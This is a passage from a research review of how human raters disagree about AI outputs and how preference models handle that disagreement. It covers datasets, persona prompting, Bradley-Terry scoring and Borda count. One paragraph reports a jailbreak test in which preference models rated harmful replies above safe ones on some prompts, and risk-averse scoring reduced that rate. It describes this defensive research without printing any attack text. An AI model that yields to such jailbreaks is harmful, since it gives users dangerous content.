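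If we weight those two groups equally and use the same formula as for Pew's survey, race accounts for about 12% of the variance in their verdicts. But there were only 23 Black and 25 White raters, so the 95% interval for the 34-point gap runs from about 7 to 61 points. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap in a typical conversation may be much smaller.

Across all 1,340 conversations, race, gender and age had effects in combination that they did not have separately. Race and gender interacted most strongly among South Asian and East Asian women. Education had a distinctive effect among Indigenous raters, but there were only ten of them. Dividing them by education leaves so few in each group that one or two unusual raters could produce the result. The statistical model pulls estimates for small groups towards the average, which makes false findings less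 likely but does not make up for having so few raters.

Professional safety experts had also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the ordinary raters' majority view in 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the expert chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts therefore seem to have applied a stricter standard. A developer who treated their labels as the truth would count many ordinary raters as mistaken when they may just accept more risk.

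Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to separate sincere disagreement from noise. Removing raters who seem careless helps, but it can also remove dissenters. Homan and colleagues used an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters as one warning sign of carelessness. They then checked the flagged raters' answers by hand, which reduces the risk, but someone with rare and settled opinions can still look careless.

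### Differences between countries and between individuals

Kirk and colleagues ranked the PRISM models by how often people preferred their answers, and the order changed with the sample. One model fell seven places when they counted only participants from Asia, and another rose seven places when they counted only those from Africa. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because rankings based on 100 randomly chosen participants also varied a lot.

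In the American sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of giving the answer a person liked best out of the four on offer. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a single model is unlikely to satisfy everyone. That may be right, but the 45% is weak evidence for it, because even if all Americans had identical preferences, the best model might give the best answer to only 45% of their questions.

Kirk and colleagues provide better evidence that the choice of raters matters. They picked a model using the ratings of only some Americans. A model chosen by 100 men tended to suit everyone else less well than one chosen by a representative group of 100. A model chosen by 100 White participants suited the population as a whole at least as well as the representative group's choice, but it was worse for people who were not White.

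Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample in each of the same five countries. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or a wedding toast. One answer was a language model's default, and the researchers had selected the other three to express opposing values or a balance between them. Most sets of answers used Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions, which are traditional versus secular values and security versus self-expression.

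Preferences varied widely within each country, but the five countries' distributions were very similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries were similar because the requests were not political, unlike the questions about abortion and homosexuality used to construct Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions. Knowing someone's nationality may therefore be of little use when helping them write a toast, even if it predicts their view of abortion.

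Differences between individuals are harder to interpret. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned the two dimensions, or roughly seven per dimension. The researchers left out cases where people chose the default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time, so they had only about three answers per dimension for each American. On the 0-to-1 scale, someone choosing at random among the three remaining options would typically land about 0.24 from the midpoint. Some of the apparent variety of values is therefore probably chance. The national averages are much more reliable because they combine thousands of people.

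### Whether the answers on offer were different enough

Raters can express a disagreement only if the answers they choose between differ in a relevant way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some raters would prefer an answer that draws on religious faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all four answers are secular, the religious raters have to choose by length or tone, and the data will not show that they wanted a religious one.

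Developers usually produce these sets by sampling each answer independently. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models this way and found that a set of four answers included a traditional one for only 15% of requests on average, and a security-minded one for 30%. When they instead told a model to write four answers together and make them represent diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

They also tested whether a model could learn values from PRISM's original answers. They replaced human raters with an AI judge that consistently favoured one kind of value. With one common training method, a model trained on the judge's preference for traditional values gave more traditional answers than the untrained model in 53% of comparisons, barely above the 50% expected if training had no effect. With the more varied answers, the figure rose to 82%. The judge had the same preferences both times,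 so the similarity of PRISM's answers must have been a large part of the problem.

PRISM may therefore understate how much people disagree about values. Similar answers also make choices less consistent, much as similar patients did in the kidney experiments. Community Alignment uses the more varied sets of answers, which give raters more opportunity to disagree, so a higher share of disagreement in that dataset would not show that its raters have more diverse values than PRISM's.

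### Too few ratings of the same things

These datasets differ in how many items each person rates and how many people rate each item. Some of the figures are averages or medians.

| Dataset | Raters | Items per rater | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 6 conversations | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 26 conversations | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| DICES-350 | 104 | 350 conversations | 104 |
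| D3CODE, after filtering | 4,309 | 32 comments | 32 |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 262 | 50 comments | 9 |
| Sexism labels | 725 | 57 tweets | 6 |

DICES-350 is the only one of these datasets in which every rater judged every item, so it can show which conversations divide people and which raters are stricter overall. But each person judged each conversation only once, so an analyst cannot tell a rater's stable objection to a particular reply from noise. PRISM has detailed information about its participants, but each had only six conversations, on different subjects, so the data show little about any one person's pattern of judgment.

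Studying combinations of characteristics also requires more raters. POPQUORN's model distinguishes ten age groups and four racial groups. Combined with two genders, that makes 80 groups for 262 people, or about three people per group on average.

PRISM's participants were all English-speaking online workers, and they were disproportionately White, Western and educated. Meta's researchers had difficulty recruiting a more representative group for Community Alignment. People over 55 struggled with the rating software and needed help by video call, and 69% of the Indian raters were men. Raters in every country also needed some English to read the instructions and explain their choices. Community Alignment therefore leaves out the preferences of Indians who speak only Hindi, even though it includes answers in Hindi.

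## Which facts about a person help a model predict their judgments

A developer who wants a model to predict people's judgments has to decide what information about them to give it. Age and gender take seconds to record, a questionnaire about politics takes minutes, and an interview takes much longer. Researchers compare these options by conditioning a model on each one, which means giving it that information to use in its predictions. They then check the predictions against held-out ratings, which the model has not seen. These ratings may come from people whose other ratings the model has learned from or from people who are entirely new to it, and a fact that seems useful in the first test can be useless in the second.

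### Age, gender, race and education

Demographics did not improve predictions in an early test. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used about 112,000 labels from 5,002 Americans who judged whether online comments were toxic. The basic model had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate final layer for each person. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, so that all the women, for example, shared one. A third kept the extra layers but assigned people to groups at random.

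Predictions for women averaged 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random groups, on a 0-to-100 score that gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight. Grouping people by age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve predictions either.

But every version of the model had already learned from other labels by the same people. If being a woman affected how someone labelled comments, her labels already reflected that effect. Demographics could still help the model predict the judgments of a person who has not labelled anything yet.

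Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much they could help. They used regressions to predict ratings in ten datasets from "persona variables", which were demographics and, in some datasets, attitudes or behaviour as well. These explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. As in the opening section's worked example, that total includes differences between the items. The published figures are enough to exclude them:

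share of disagreement about the same item = persona share / (1 − item share)

| Judgment | Persona variables' share of all variance | Share of disagreement about the same item |
|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability of an action, mostly American raters | 9.7% | 15% |
| Social acceptability of an action, volunteers from 87 countries | 0.5% | 1% |
| Toxicity, with attitudes and behaviour included | 10.6% | 14% |
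| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | 2.9% | 4% |
| Vote for US president in 2012 | 72% | 72% |

The first two rows are the closest to moral judgments, but their results differ too much for either to be a reliable guide to a new dataset. The vote is a single question, so there is no variation between items to exclude. Its persona variables also included people's attitudes and behaviour, which probably account for much of the 72%.

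Hu and Collier also put the persona variables into language models' prompts, which improved predictions modestly, and most where the variables were strongly related to the answers. On survey questions, the best model captured up to 81% of the variance that a regression trained on real answers could explain. A better model could therefore not have gained much from the same variables, because they explained little of the variation in most ratings.

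*Beyond Demographics*, a later study by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), trained a language model on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. For new texts rated by people in the training data, adding each rater's age, gender, race and education improved the model's predictions. Adding an arbitrary ID number for each rater improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID number made no further difference. For people who were not in the training data, demographics barely improved on predictions from the text alone.

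Demographics helped with familiar raters partly because they sometimes identified the individual. If only one rater is an Asian woman in her sixties with a graduate degree, the model can use those four facts to learn her personal habits. Orlikowski and colleagues confirmed this by comparing raters who had a unique combination of attributes with raters who had a common one. Demographics substantially improved predictions only for the first group. A developer who tested the model only on familiar raters would mistake what it had learned about one woman for knowledge of how older Asian women judge texts.

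### Past ratings and value profiles

A model can predict a person's judgments from their earlier ratings or from a summary of those ratings. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra, et al., 2025) tested both. One language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model predicted the person's other ratings from this profile. For comparison, the researchers trained versions of the second model that received the ratings themselves, the person's demographics, or nothing about the person. They trained on half of the raters and tested on the other half.

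They measured how useful each kind of information was by how much it reduced the model's loss on held-out ratings. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the answer the person really chose:

loss = −log₂(probability given to the actual answer)

usable information = average loss without the information − average loss with it

Suppose a model that has no information about a person assigns her actual answers a probability of 50%, which is a loss of 1 bit. Given her past ratings, the probability rises to 65% and the loss falls to 0.62 bits, so the ratings contain 0.38 bits of usable information. Given a value profile instead, the probability rises to 61%, so the profile contains 0.29 bits. The profile therefore preserves 0.29/0.38, or about 76%, of the usable information in the ratings.

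The six datasets covered American and British opinion surveys, hate speech, the safety of chatbot replies (DICES), preferences between chatbot answers (PRISM) and moral judgments (ValuePrism). Two had fewer than 10,000 ratings each, which is too few for firm comparisons. On the four large ones, past ratings improved predictions the most, and the best profiles preserved over 70% of the usable information in those ratings. As the example shows, predictions of someone's next rating can still be far from certain when 76% of that information is preserved.

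Demographics usually helped least, and their small benefit was not statistically significant. The exception was OpinionQA, the American survey, where demographics contained more usable information than the profiles because political affiliation predicted many of the answers. Combining demographics with a profile generally gave the best predictions, so neither can replace the other.

Sorensen and colleagues then sorted people into a few clusters, each with one shared profile. Two clusters preserved 60% of the usable information on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA. Eight clusters did about as well as individual profiles.

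The two datasets were easy to summarize for different reasons. On OpinionQA, one cluster was mostly liberals and the other almost entirely conservatives. On DICES, one profile described a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a strong reaction to it, and the clusters cut across all the demographic groups. This difference in tolerance looks like the person component from the opening section, a person's general strictness, and a model could learn almost nothing about it from a user's age or race.

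ValuePrism was harder to reduce to a few clusters. Sorensen and colleagues treated each of about 4,500 values, rights and duties in this dataset as a rater with its own verdicts on actions. For example, refusing a vaccine is approved under individual liberty but condemned under the collective good. The result shows that these values don't fall into a handful of types. People could still fall into a few types if they tend to hold the same values together.

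### Interviews and attitude surveys

A new user has no past ratings, so a developer has to ask for other information. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compares predictions based on interviews, survey answers, demographics and short descriptions that people wrote of themselves. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), models based on interviews with 1,052 people predicted those people's answers to the US General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Because this score is relative to the reliability ceiling, a score of 85% for a participant who repeated 80% of her answers would mean that the model matched 68% of them.

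*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that structured survey answers worked about as well as interviews, and that both worked much better than age, gender, race and political ideology alone. This is encouraging because questionnaires are much cheaper than interviews. However, in one version of the comparison, the model received a person's answers to every General Social Survey question except the one it had to predict. Some of those answers may have been to very similar questions, since surveys often ask several questions about one subject. A short general questionnaire would probably not predict as well.

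Fröhling and colleagues tested ways to choose which facts about a person to give a language model. For each of 20 target questions in four American and German surveys, they gave the model five facts about each respondent and compared the predicted distribution of answers with the real one. Selecting the five survey items that correlated most strongly with the target question worked best. Asking the model which items mattered worked less well, and its choices varied between attempts. Fröhling and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Hwang and colleagues, in which the three past opinions closest in meaning to the question were as useful as demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions together.

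Choosing facts by their correlation with the target question requires a survey in which people have already answered it. Fröhling and colleagues also judged the methods by the whole population's answers, so the best five facts for that purpose may not be the best for predicting one respondent. Still, their results agree with the regressions by Hu and Collier. A fact's usefulness depends on how closely it is related to the target question. A user's answer to a question about assisted suicide will probably help a model predict their view of euthanasia more than a long list of demographic facts would.

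### Stereotypes from demographic prompts

Many developers skip data collection and tell a language model to answer as, say, a conservative woman of 60. Its answers then depend on whatever associations it has learned between such labels and opinions.

In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested three older models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2) on 10,000 self-driving car dilemmas. They gave the models personas that differed in age, education, gender, income, politics, religion or culture. They then calculated each persona's nine Moral Machine preferences, such as sparing the young, and measured how far apart the preferences of opposite personas were.

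Real progressives and conservatives made similar choices, but the choices of GPT-4o's progressive and conservative personas were 0.48 apart. If that whole difference lay in one preference, the probability of sparing a group would differ by 24 percentage points. Much of the difference concerned social status. The conservative persona favoured people of high status, while the progressive persona reversed the model's usual preference and favoured people of low status. The political label made GPT-4o's predictions worse. Its choices as a progressive were at a distance of 1.16 from those of actual progressives, while its choices without a persona were at a distance of 0.85 from those of people in general.

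Personas sometimes seemed to help. With 13 of the 14 personas, GPT-3.5's judgments were closer to those of the corresponding group than its judgments without a persona were to those of people in general. But without a persona, GPT-3.5 was further from people in general than GPT-4o was, so almost any change might have helped.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested how well 23 models predict people's ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Without a persona, the models' answers were closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters, and closest to those of people with a college degree. Personas improved the predictions of 10 of the 11 base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Among the 12 models with that training, personas helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two.

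The errors were largest for offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's ratings were 0.003 above the average for all raters, but telling the instruction-trained models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. Black raters' ratings were 0.052 above average, and telling the models to answer as a Black person raised the models' ratings by 0.080.

That second figure is less clearly an exaggeration than it appears. White raters were 0.018 below average, so a model that started from their ratings would have to move by 0.070 to match Black raters. Occhipinti and colleagues have better evidence in the full distribution of the model's answers. Naming Black raters' race in the prompt was meant to make the model represent them, but it moved the distribution further from their answers.

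Demographic prompts can also exaggerate the differences between groups and understate the differences within them. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer questions from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey as if they were particular respondents. Political views explained about 10% of the variance in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variance in the models' answers. This was an extreme case. For the typical combination of question and demographic characteristic, the characteristic explained 3 to 14 percentage points more of the variance in the models' answers than in real people's, when the models gave single answers. The more capable models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

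Some exaggeration is unavoidable when a model gives its single best guess. Suppose that 60% of conservatives and 40% of liberals agree with a statement, and that the two groups are equally large. Politics then explains 4% of the variance (0.1²/0.25). If the model knows only people's politics, its best guess is that every conservative agrees and every liberal disagrees, which is right 60% of the time. These guesses are as accurate as possible given that information, but politics explains 100% of their variance, so they greatly exaggerate the difference between the groups.

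Chen and colleagues also asked the models for the probability of each answer, which should avoid this problem. The models still exaggerated, typically by 3 to 10 percentage points where they reliably produced valid answers, so best guesses explain only part of the exaggeration.

The models' guesses about individuals were not accurate either. Chen and colleagues compared them with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real respondents with similar demographics. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time and no model beat it. On the World Values Survey, which included questions about what is morally justifiable, the table was right about 39% of the time and the models were 11 to 22 percentage points worse. The comparison favours the table, which uses thousands of real answers that the models did not receive. But a developer who has those answers has little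 reason to use a language model to guess from the same demographics.

Simulated members of a group can also give sets of answers that are too similar to each other. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) describes simulated people answering questions about retirement. When the simulations were based only on demographics, the answers clustered around the most common ones and formed fewer distinct combinations than real people's answers did. Adding survey answers about each person increased the variety, though by different amounts on different scales.

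### Estimating what a population thinks

Demographics can help estimate a group's opinion even when they do little to predict an individual's judgment. Suppose 60% of older people and 40% of younger people condemn an act. Guessing a person's verdict from their age would be right only 60% of the time. But if a population is half old and half young, and 80% of survey respondents are old, 56% of respondents will condemn the act, compared with 50% of the population. Weighting each age group by its share of the population, which statisticians call post-stratification, corrects this error. It works because the unexplained differences between individuals largely cancel out in a group's average.

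Language models are also better at predicting how a group's answers are distributed than at predicting individuals' answers. The models that Chen and colleagues tested came close to the overall distribution of American answers when asked for it directly, but they predicted individuals' answers no better than the lookup table did. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) similarly finds that asking a model for a demographic group's distribution of answers is generally more accurate than simulating the group's members one at a time.

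*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how people would answer questions in countries and on topics that have no survey data. A language model selects the demographic characteristics relevant to a question, and the method divides the country's population into groups by those characteristics. The model then writes several different perspectives for each group and predicts a distribution of answers from each. The method averages these distributions to get an estimate for each group, then averages the group estimates to get one for the country.

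Wu and colleagues tested this on 28,763 combinations of country and question. They measured error with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the predicted and real distributions are identical. The error was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages models trained on text from different communities.

Representing variation within groups made the estimates more accurate. With only one perspective per group, the error for countries rose from 0.211 to 0.314. Wu and colleagues also checked the estimates for demographic subgroups against individual survey records, in case errors for different groups had cancelled out. The error for subgroups was 0.267 with several perspectives and 0.381 with one.

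An error of 0.267 is still large. On a question with two answers, predicting an 80–20 split when the real one is 50–50 gives an error of 0.27 or less, depending on the base of the logarithm. Some of the error could come from chance variation in small subgroups, but the estimates can't replace a survey, and Wu and colleagues advise against using them that way.

The method also worked slightly better when it counted all groups equally than when it weighted them by population (0.268 compared with 0.275 for one model). Weighting by population should work better if the estimates for each group are accurate, but Wu and colleagues found larger errors in the larger groups, which helps explain the result. The result also suggests that part of the method's success comes from generating a variety of answers, whether or not each group's answers are right. Demographics still contribute something, since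 removing them usually made the estimates worse.

Developers can also use demographic records to audit a model by comparing its predictions with real answers in each group. Wu and Bodhwani think the most defensible use of such attributes is to define and audit a population. They recommend including questions that different groups answer in much the same way, because a model that wrongly predicts disagreement on them is relying on stereotypes. They also warn that, as in the rating datasets, dividing people more finely leaves fewer in each group.

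### The privacy cost of better predictions

A person's answers to similar questions best predict her judgments, and a written profile based on those answers is a reasonable substitute. Both reveal more about her than her age does. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a value profile is a guess about what someone believes, and that she may not want anyone to make that guess.

The guess can also be wrong, because people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. If a model assumes that a user opposes euthanasia because she considers life sacred, but her reason is that she fears pressure from relatives, it could misjudge her views on abortion. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people read and correct their profiles, or write their own. A paragraph of text is far easier for a user to read and correct than the internal numbers of a recommendation system.

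Another compromise is to group people into clusters that share a profile. On two of the datasets, eight shared profiles predicted people's ratings about as well as individual profiles did, so a developer could store one cluster label per user and delete the ratings. How well this protects users' privacy depends on what separates the clusters. A label that records how strictly someone judges chatbot replies is fairly harmless. But on OpinionQA, almost everyone in one of the two clusters was conservative, so that label would reveal their likely politics, even though the model that wrote the profiles never saw anyone's political affiliation.

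## How preference models handle unexplained disagreement

Developers use ratings like those in PRISM and Community Alignment to train a preference model, also called a reward model, which scores each possible answer by how much people would like it. They then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. Most preference models receive the question and the answer but no information about the rater. If two raters disagree, such a model cannot represent who they are or why they differ, so the assumptions in its formula determine how it handles the disagreement.

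### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which the researchers behind the YouGov stories and the kidney experiments also used. It turns choices between pairs into scores by assuming that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. If the data contain only one pair of answers, the best fit is

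score of A − score of B = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)

Suppose 60% of raters choose A and 40% choose B. The gap between the two answers' scores is then ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Because each answer has only one score, the model can only treat the 40% as random error, as if everyone had the same scores and picked the lower-scoring answer 40% of the time by chance. But the gap would also be 0.41 if 60% of people always preferred A and 40% always preferred B.

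When 60% of people choose A over B, each person may have a fixed preference, or everyone may be picking A 60% of the time at random. Asking each person twice separates these cases. People with fixed preferences give the same answer both times, while people picking at random give matching answers with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. The same 60–40 split would also occur if 20% of people preferred A and the other 80% had no preference but had to choose, so half of them picked A.

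| Population | Share choosing A | Two different people disagree | One person's two answers match | Would say "can't decide" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always prefer A, 40% always prefer B | 60% | 48% | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| 20% prefer A, 80% are undecided | 60% | 48% | 60% | 80% |

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves the general result that anonymous forced choices reveal the share of people who choose each answer, but not how much of the disagreement is stable or how many people are undecided. To measure stable disagreement, researchers can subtract how often people disagree with themselves from how often they disagree with others. The difference is 48 percentage points for the first population in the table, 0 for the second and 8 for the third.

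Repeated questions still can't show that people are undecided. The match rate of 60% in the last row would also occur if half the population picked A 80% of the time and the other half 40%. To rule this out, researchers have to let people decline to choose.

A few repeated answers are enough to distinguish fixed preferences from pure chance. If everyone chose at random in the 60–40 ratio, ten people would all repeat their answers only about 0.1% of the time. Mixed cases are harder to identify because, with 200 people, the match rate for one pair has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. Saravanan and colleagues also assume that people do not repeat their first answer from memory.

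The distinction matters because later training can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. In the standard method, the developer rewards high scores but penalises the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. A parameter, β, sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal result, which Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use in their analysis, is

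new odds of A over B = original odds × e^(score gap / β)

If the chatbot originally gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives A 98% of the time. This is sensible if everyone slightly prefers A, but if 40% of users have a settled preference for B, they almost never get the answer they want. With β equal to 1, the chatbot would give A 60% of the time, matching the population's split.

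### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the preference model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, her mood and the instructions she received.

They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. In this example, 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points, so including it raises average benefit by 3.2 points (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1). But raters indicate only which answer they prefer, not how much it matters to them. Since 80% choose the answer that leaves out the grant, the preference model scores that answer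 higher by ln(4), or 1.39.

With more than two answers, pooled training does not simply follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

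| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The preference model gives B the highest score, although 60% of people prefer A to B and the same 60% prefer A to C. No single set of scores can reproduce all these percentages. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), Bradley-Terry training finds the closest fit, which depends on which pairs the data contain. In this example, B comes first if the developer samples the three answers equally often. With the same opinions, A comes first if C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled answers.

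Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew surveys to test how common this problem might be. They estimated how much respondents valued each option, then changed how often each option appeared in simulated comparisons. The ranking changed for 20% of the questions and the top option for 9%. The estimates came from a model of people's survey answers rather than from real comparisons, so the percentages are only a rough guide to chatbot data.

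They also show that pooled training can favour a mediocre answer. In their example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones, and a third group slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but pooled training ranks medium ones first. However, medium summaries win only 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so a developer would need very many ratings to notice any difference.

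Whether Borda count is a bad rule depends on what the developer wants. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it as favouring answers that many people find acceptable over answers with deep support. That could be a reasonable aim for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer. Maximising average benefit instead risks catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. But developers who use pooled training adopt Borda count whether or not they mean to. Raters who know this can gain by misreporting their preferences, for example by marking down a strong competitor to their favourite answer.

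Pooled training handles some disagreement correctly. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the model ranks answers by their average value. Variation from tired or distracted raters may nearly meet this condition. The Pell Grant example violates it, because people's reactions to the grant vary far more than their reactions to other content.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, however many there are, even if people with stronger preferences choose more consistently. Knowing which choices came from the same person helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing preference strength across people, because a Bradley-Terry model fitted to one person measures her preferences relative to her own inconsistency. Someone who always gives the same answer may care a great deal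 or may just be careful.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained preference models that predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, each answer has an average score and a standard deviation, and

probability of choosing A over B = Φ((average of A − average of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some people love and others hate gets a large variance, while one that everybody finds mediocre gets a small one.

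The researchers tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in one half and the less harmful answer in the other. The models did not know which instruction the raters had followed. The researchers calculated r², the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread of possible scores for each answer. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and only 0.53 for the two combined, a drop that indicated the models were missing information. The exact share is less trustworthy, because another version of the model gave 0.41 for the same combined data.

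The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A standard preference model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The second version of the distributional model did worse, at 32%, when the researchers used its average scores. When they instead judged each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores, the rate fell to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful replies was 66%, compared with 68%. The improvement therefore came from being cautious about replies whose predicted scores varied widely.

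A wide distribution could reflect settled differences of opinion or noise, so a developer could use it to find contested answers but not to decide whether a chatbot should adapt to each user.

Later researchers have extended this idea in several ways. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains models to predict the share of people who prefer each answer. If everyone's preferences are stable, this is the share of people on each side, but the method doesn't require that assumption. It needs several raters per question, because even with ten, the estimate of a 60% share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats different groups' preferences as separate goals and looks for chatbots that can't be changed to suit one group better without suiting another worse.

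Shirali and colleagues adjust the standard training formula to account for the variance between people, which they estimate from pairs of choices by the same person. They also found a formula that recovers the ranking by average value exactly, but it requires a rating from every type of person and uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. In a test with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, it raised a preference model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. They prove that with more than three types, any formula of this kind has to discard the comparisons on which types disagree. The alternative is to train a separate preference model for each type and average the scores, which takes more computation.

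### Hidden groups

A mixture model assumes that the population consists of a few types of people, each with its own scores. For two types,

probability of choosing A over B = share of type 1 × probability for type 1 + share of type 2 × probability for type 2

This model can represent the 60–40 split as two opposed camps, but the camps are hard to find when nobody has labelled them. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, a 2026 review, cites a proof that different mixtures of camps can produce exactly the same pairwise choices. Complete rankings contain more information. The review reports that when people rank six answers, researchers can recover two camps except in rare special cases, but they can't always recover four.

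*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues for asking raters in chatbot training to compare three answers instead of two. A ranking of three answers shows which preferences the same rater holds. In the Borda example, a ranking of B, C, A would show that the people who prefer B to A also prefer C to A, which anonymous pairs would not show.

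Even if the types are real, a mixture model leaves out differences between people of the same type. A few clusters worked well for value profiles on some datasets, but they may not work as well on others.

### Individuals who borrow strength from a group

Hierarchical models give everyone their own scores but assume that those scores vary around a group average. With this approach, which statisticians call partial pooling, predictions for someone with few ratings are close to the average and become more personal as that person rates more.

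The invented study in the opening section shows how it works. People's general strictness had a variance of 8, while their reactions to particular cases and noise had a combined variance of 37. To estimate how strict a new person is, we can average how far her ratings of different cases lie above her compatriots' ratings of the same cases. We then multiply this average by a weight:

weight = 8 / (8 + 37 / number of ratings)

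Suppose her ratings are on average 6 points stricter than her compatriots'.

| Number of ratings | Weight | Estimated strictness above average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 4.9 |

A model that pooled everyone would estimate her difference from the average as 0 in every row, and one that treated her separately would estimate it as 6. After two ratings, partial pooling attributes most of the 6 points to noise and the cases she happened to see, but after 20 it attributes most of them to her.

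*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies a hierarchical model to data from the Moral Machine. It describes each group of potential victims by 18 features, such as being old, female or a doctor. Each user has a weight for each feature, and these weights vary around those of the user's group. The model also learns which weights tend to go together. If people who value infants highly also value pregnant women highly, a single choice about an infant is evidence of how much a user values both.

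The researchers trained the model on each user's first eight choices and tested it on the other five, with samples of 4 to 128 users. A model that treated each user separately didn't improve with more users, because it couldn't use one person's choices to predict another's. The hierarchical model improved consistently as users were added. It was also more accurate than a model with the same weights for everyone, so even eight choices contained useful information about a person's values.

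Moral Machine users hardly ever saw the same dilemma twice, but the same features recurred across dilemmas. The hierarchical model can therefore separate some opinion from noise by assuming that a person's opinion about a dilemma is the sum of their opinions about its features. If someone has a stable opinion that doesn't fit this assumption, such as caring about a victim's age only when the victim is crossing legally, the model still treats it as noise.

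*Undertone* (2026) uses partial pooling to learn a person's taste in images from about ten ratings. Ten ratings cannot determine hundreds of weights, so the method mostly adjusts a person's weights in directions where other people are known to differ. *PEBS* (2026) makes a similar correction for how each rater uses the scale when training chatbot preference models. Both methods work best for people who differ from the average in familiar ways. A person who has an unusual combination of values and has given few ratings will look more conventional than she is.

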